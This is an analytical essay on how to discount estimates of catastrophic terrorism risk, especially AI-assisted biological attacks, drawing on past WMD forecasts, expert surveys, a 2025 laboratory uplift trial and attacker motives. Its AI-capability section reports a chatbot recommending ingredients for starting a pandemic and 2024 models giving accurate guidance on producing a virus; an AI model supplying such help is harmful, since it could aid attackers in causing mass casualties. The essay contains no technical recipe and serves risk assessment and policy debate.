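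Even eighteen months may be too many to count, because an attacker who began when o3 came out might need a year or more to finish. Righetti's 1.0% for AI-assisted attacks applies only after AI passes two capability thresholds, and no published trial has found that a model passes the threshold for laboratory work. No quiet years count against that figure yet, so its D is 1.

### The experts' record

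A forecaster who has overestimated one danger may overestimate the next. If WMD experts in the 2000s gave rates several times too high, and today's experts have the same tendency, today's estimates should come down, even though the experts making them know that decades have passed without a catastrophic attack.

The formula for D can give a rough size for this correction. If all the experts' yearly rates are wrong by the same factor, which is 1 if they are right on average, and a = 1, the correction is 1/(1 + E), where E is the number of attacks the experts' own figures implied for the period.

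The next table is only an illustration. Its last column is based on a 50% chance that today's experts share the old bias and a 50% chance that they have none.

| Forecasts used as evidence | Attacks they implied | Correction if the bias carries over fully | Correction if there is an even chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, nuclear question only | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Lugar survey, all four kinds of attack, medians | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
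| Lugar survey, all four kinds of attack, averages | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The same averages plus the 2015 Delphi study | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| All of these plus both Allison forecasts and the Graham-Talent commission | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The last row goes too far because it counts some quiet years two or three times, and Allison contributed to several of the forecasts in it. The row above is more defensible because the Lugar survey and the Delphi study covered successive decades, so each tests forecasts against different years. But together they still provide only two decades of evidence, however many experts took part.

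Whether the old bias carries over is a matter of judgement. The median expert in the recent survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, while the Lugar survey's average for a major biological attack implies 3.9%. The epidemic had to kill more than 100,000 people, whereas the attack only had to cause "numerous fatalities". That difference in severity could account for the whole gap, though experts might have become more cautious.

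The 2025 laboratory trial gives more direct evidence about today's forecasters. It showed that the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists had overestimated how much AI would help novices, and they then lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a correction factor of 0.67, close to the middle of the table's last column. The revised figure already includes this correction, so applying the whole correction again would lower the estimate too much.

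A track record provides little evidence about very low estimates. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a scientific group that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information. If one panel puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 0.03%, it would take about 1,100 years without the event to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The correction in the table therefore depends on the assumption that experts who exaggerated risks of several percent a year also exaggerate risks of a fraction of a percent.

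### From capability to attempts

Many people who gave earlier warnings inferred what terrorists would do from what they could get hold of. In the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the national security analyst Peter Bergen describes how the CIA learned that a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist had met Osama bin Laden before the 2001 attacks and shown him a sketch of how to build a bomb. The discovery intensified the Bush administration's fears. The meeting was good evidence of al-Qaeda's interest, but Bergen points out that making a sketch is very far from building a weapon.

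The same leap appears in writing about AI. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* (2025), describes a former UN weapons inspector who brought the White House a container of ingredients that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert concludes that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. The demonstration showed that a chatbot could list ingredients, but it did not test whether a novice could make anything from them, and it could not show how many people would want to.

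A capability test mainly helps estimate how many people can make a weapon, which is only one factor in a risk estimate. If AI increases the number of people able to attack elevenfold, the number of attacks rises elevenfold only if the newly able people are as likely to try as those who were already able. If they are a tenth as likely to try, the number of attacks doubles.

In Righetti's model, the number of people who could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles rises from 89,000 to 981,000 when AI passes both thresholds. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the added people have no PhD in biology, and he expects people without one to try much less often than people with one.

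The model bases the share of people who try on the history of terrorism and other violence, so it already accounts for most of what the old warnings left out. A further discount for that missing step would again count the same evidence twice. It would be partly justified, though, because Righetti set some of his rates higher than the public record suggests. His count of past cases gave 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, but he used 0.03. Using 0.01, and still doubling it once AI passes the thresholds, lowers the result from 0.17% to 0.15% without AI and from 1.4% to 0.8% with it.

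The next table keeps the rest of his model fixed and varies how people without a PhD respond to AI that has passed both thresholds.

| How willingness to try changes | Yearly risk of an epidemic | Compared with Righetti's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Newly able people are a tenth as likely to try | 0.35% | 0.25 times |
| No change | 0.8% | 0.6 times |
| Twice as many people try (Righetti's assumption) | 1.4% | 1 |
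| Ten times as many people try | 5.9% | 4.3 times |

A better account of motives can therefore raise a risk estimate as well as lower it. Even if nobody becomes more willing to try, the estimated risk with AI is nearly five times the 0.17% estimated from the same inputs without it, because the people who already try are more likely to succeed.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly separates catastrophic terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. It rates the transfer of AI capabilities as unlikely to increase attempts but highly likely to increase the success rate, with moderate confidence. If that is right, an analyst should discount claims that AI will create many new attackers, but not claims that it will help existing ones.

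It is also unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report identifies converting capabilities into risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence. Evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several, and developers withhold some results for security reasons.

### Starting from the attackers

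Some analysts would lower AI risk estimates much further, based on what AI would change for the people who carry out attacks. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin took this approach in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel. They accept that language models can make propaganda, recruitment and planning more efficient, but find limited evidence that the models fundamentally alter the nature of terrorism. Terrorists generally prefer technology that is reliable and easy to get.

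The death tolls of past attacks support this view. In 2016 Omar Mateen killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at a nightclub in Orlando. Bergen notes that this was about ten times the toll of the anthrax letters, although Mateen had no training from a terrorist group and Bruce Ivins was one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States. On New Year's Day 2025, a supporter of Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck. When guns and trucks are available, an attacker with a few weeks to prepare has little reason to spend that time learning virology.

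Large organisations have also shown little interest in contagious agents. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill the groups' own supporters. Covid-19 showed what an epidemic can do, but it does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons.

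Skilled people very rarely become attackers. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University comments in Transformer that having the skills to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to the same article. If those graduates work for 40 years, there are up to 400,000 of them at any time, or ten million person-years in 25 years. Ivins is the one known killer among them, which gives a rate of 0.1 per million a year. Righetti assumes a rate of 0.3 per million for PhDs attempting an attack with a contagious virus, which Ivins did not use. This rough check suggests that Righetti's rate is on the high side, unless many attempts never become public.

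An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI laboratories to consider how probable a threat is as well as how large, and to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons alongside their WMD specialists. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by lone individuals, more than it creates new forms of terrorism. It also predicts that AI will strengthen the authorities who try to stop attacks.

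This case is strongest against predictions that many ordinary extremists will turn to biology once a chatbot can teach it, and weaker against the danger from a few unusual people. In Righetti's model, only a handful of people in the world try each year, so the yearly risk could be 1% even if terrorists in general don't change their habits.

### Whether AI changes the old pattern

The opposing argument is that terrorists failed with WMD because they lacked expertise, which AI can now supply. If so, the low rate of past attacks would be a poor guide to future risk, however long the record.

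Allison suggested something similar in 2018, before today's AI systems existed. He wrote that terrorists had mostly been "technically challenged" and that the threat could change "dramatically overnight" if they gained technical skill. His examples show how much al-Qaeda depended on a few talented people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one man, Ibrahim al-Asiri, appears to have been behind the group's advances in bomb-making. When talent is that scarce, a tool that replaces even part of it could make such groups much more dangerous.

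*Dark Speculation* (2025) presents a related argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that there is little or no overlap between the people who know how to make a bioweapon and the people who would want to use one. AI could give people in the second group the skills of the first. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, likewise argues that lack of capability has constrained mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, because wanting to cause mass harm takes no specialised knowledge.

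Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct challenge to the old barriers in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and can't easily write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical work, and they report conversations in which three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

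Accurate explanations may not lead to successful experiments, however. The laboratory trial of 2025 used newer models than theirs, and novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. This is evidence against a large effect on ordinary beginners, but weaker evidence about someone as determined as the Norwegian, because the participants had no comparable motive. However, he is a single case, and analysts remember him because he succeeded.

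Bergen reviews ricin plots that produced no attack and the chemical weapons of Islamic State. The group had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it could make mustard gas only at low concentrations. He attributes these failures to high barriers, which he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower. In one study he cites, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, after members of Islamic State had trained the group in person. Boko Haram's use of AI did not involve WMD, but it shows that terrorist organisations are learning to use AI for operations as well as propaganda.

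Bergen also argues that terrorists are often well educated. Of 79 people involved in five major jihadist attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Educated recruits may find AI easier to use, but terrorist groups had such people for decades and still failed with biological weapons, so a general scientific education was not enough.

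His reason for taking the present warnings more seriously is less convincing. He says they feel like reality instead of political hype because they come from AI industry leaders, not politicians. Garwin and most of the experts in the Lugar survey weren't politicians either. Industry leaders know more about their models than outsiders do, but that gives them no special knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack.

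The disagreement is about why so few people have attempted catastrophic WMD attacks. If few people wanted to, AI will change little. If people were willing but thought the task was hopeless, attempts could rise quickly as it became easier. Righetti observes that people are less likely to start a year-long project with a 1% chance of success than a three-month project with a 20% chance. The low rate of past attempts may therefore partly reflect a lack of capability. Either explanation would account for decades without a catastrophic attack, so that record can't show which is correct.

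Counting attempts could show whether AI has raised the risk much sooner than counting epidemics would. Righetti's figures imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide without AI and 5.2 with it. With complete records, three or four years of data would typically be enough to favour one of those rates over the other by 20 to 1. But public records are far from complete. Police may keep foiled plots secret, and in the United States no rule requires state and local authorities to report such cases to the federal government. Intelligence agencies are probably better placed to notice a rise than any outside forecaster.

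The rate of attempts could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five to more than 15 a year during the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no connection to a group. A publicised plot might inspire imitators. An average from past decades might not reflect such an increase until it was well under way.

The discount should also vary by type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring uplift separately for each type of actor. Lone individuals mainly gain information and still have to do the physical work, while organised groups can combine the information with skilled members and equipment. Insiders can get around controls that would stop an outsider. Righetti's model leaves out larger groups, so evidence that lone novices gain little from AI does not show that an organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo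 would gain little.

### Failed predictions of doom

Some critics of AI warnings appeal to a much wider record than WMD terrorism. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, from the bombing of cities to overpopulation. He finds that experts usually begin with a sound argument that an extreme outcome is possible. Popular versions then claim it will happen soon, without good evidence for the timing. People wait twenty or thirty years and gradually lose interest.

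Landau-Taylor mostly discusses the fear that AI itself will exterminate humanity, and he mentions engineered pandemics only as a fear that never caught on with the public. But Schelling's contemporaries made the same leap from "possible" to "soon" about nuclear terrorism, and AI capability tests encourage people to repeat it. Landau-Taylor also accepts that each prediction needs to be judged separately on its technical merits.

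Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejected this style of argument in 2024. His example was a claim that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be harmless, and AI will therefore be harmless too. Anyone can answer with cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use failed warnings as evidence, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. Examples chosen to make a point show only that at least one warning has failed, which everyone already knew.

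He applies the same standard to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is no better as evidence that dangerous AI is possible than the coffee story is as evidence that AI is safe.

Alexander's objection works well against lists of unrelated scares, but less well against the record of WMD forecasts, because those forecasts concerned the same type of event as the AI estimates and came from similar experts. The Lugar survey is also close to the unbiased sample that he says would carry some weight, since its organisers chose the panel before anyone knew the outcome.

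Even a completely unreliable warning does not make a danger less likely. Suppose 10% of feared hazards are real, and experts warn about 90% of the real ones and 60% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a hazard is real from 10% to 14%. If experts warn about real and harmless hazards equally often, the chance stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if they were less likely to warn about real hazards. Landau-Taylor's history is therefore a reason to ignore alarm itself and look at evidence like laboratory trials and counts of attempts.

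Bergen ends his article by quoting Schelling's 1962 remark that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Twenty years later, Schelling made something like the opposite error when he expected terrorists to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI-assisted attack is also unfamiliar, but that alone is no reason to think it likely or unlikely.

### Whether the probabilities are any use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They would stop using the estimates in public policy rather than discount them. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a tested theory or a good track record, and they argue that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

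Their argument about track records is the most relevant to terrorism. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. The more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, so no real track record could reveal the exaggeration.

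They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also penalizes a missed event heavily but an excessive estimate of a rare event only slightly, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range.

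Researchers have more evidence about biological attacks than about extinction, because they can count past plots and measure how well novices do in a laboratory. But nobody has observed how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, or how AI would affect the number of people who try. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies almost fully to those two inputs, and any estimate that multiplies by them is no more reliable than they are.

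Aryeh Englander, replying to the essay in the comments on the authors' blog, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim that it is too small to justify restrictions. He favours policies that would be reasonable across a range of possible risk levels. For biological attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate because it would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. A ban on openly released AI models is harder to defend because it would place a large burden on people who might never have contributed to the danger.

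A high risk estimate is not necessarily the cautious choice, because acting on an exaggerated risk can also do great harm. Bergen notes that fear of Saddam Hussein passing WMD to al-Qaeda helped lead the United States into war in Iraq, where the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 civilians.

### Why the discounts don't multiply

Each AI risk estimate needs its own adjustment, depending on what went into it. It would be wrong to multiply 0.39 for the quiet years, 0.38 for the experts' record and 0.25 for the missing motives, and cut every estimate by a factor of 27. The same quiet decades produced both the 0.39 and the 0.38, and a lack of willing attackers is one explanation for those decades. The 0.39 also applies only to a forecast of about 7% a year.

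| Estimate or claim | Quiet years | Experts' record (illustrative) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear forecast of 7% a year, made in 2004 | 0.39 | No further discount | No further discount |
| Righetti's 0.15% without AI help | 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Close to 1 |
| The 2025 survey's 1.5%, if AI matches virologists | 0.98 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Below 1 if the experts inferred attempts from capability |
| Righetti's 1.0%, if AI passes both thresholds | 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | From about 0.25 to above 4 |
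| "AI passed a virology test, so an attack is likely" | No figure to discount | No figure to discount | Needs an estimate of attempts first |

The experts' record alone would lower Righetti's 1.0% estimate to between 0.6% and 0.9%, a small change compared with his 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Measurements of uplift matter more, because replacing the hypothetical uplift in his model with the result of the 2025 laboratory trial lowers the estimated risk about sevenfold.
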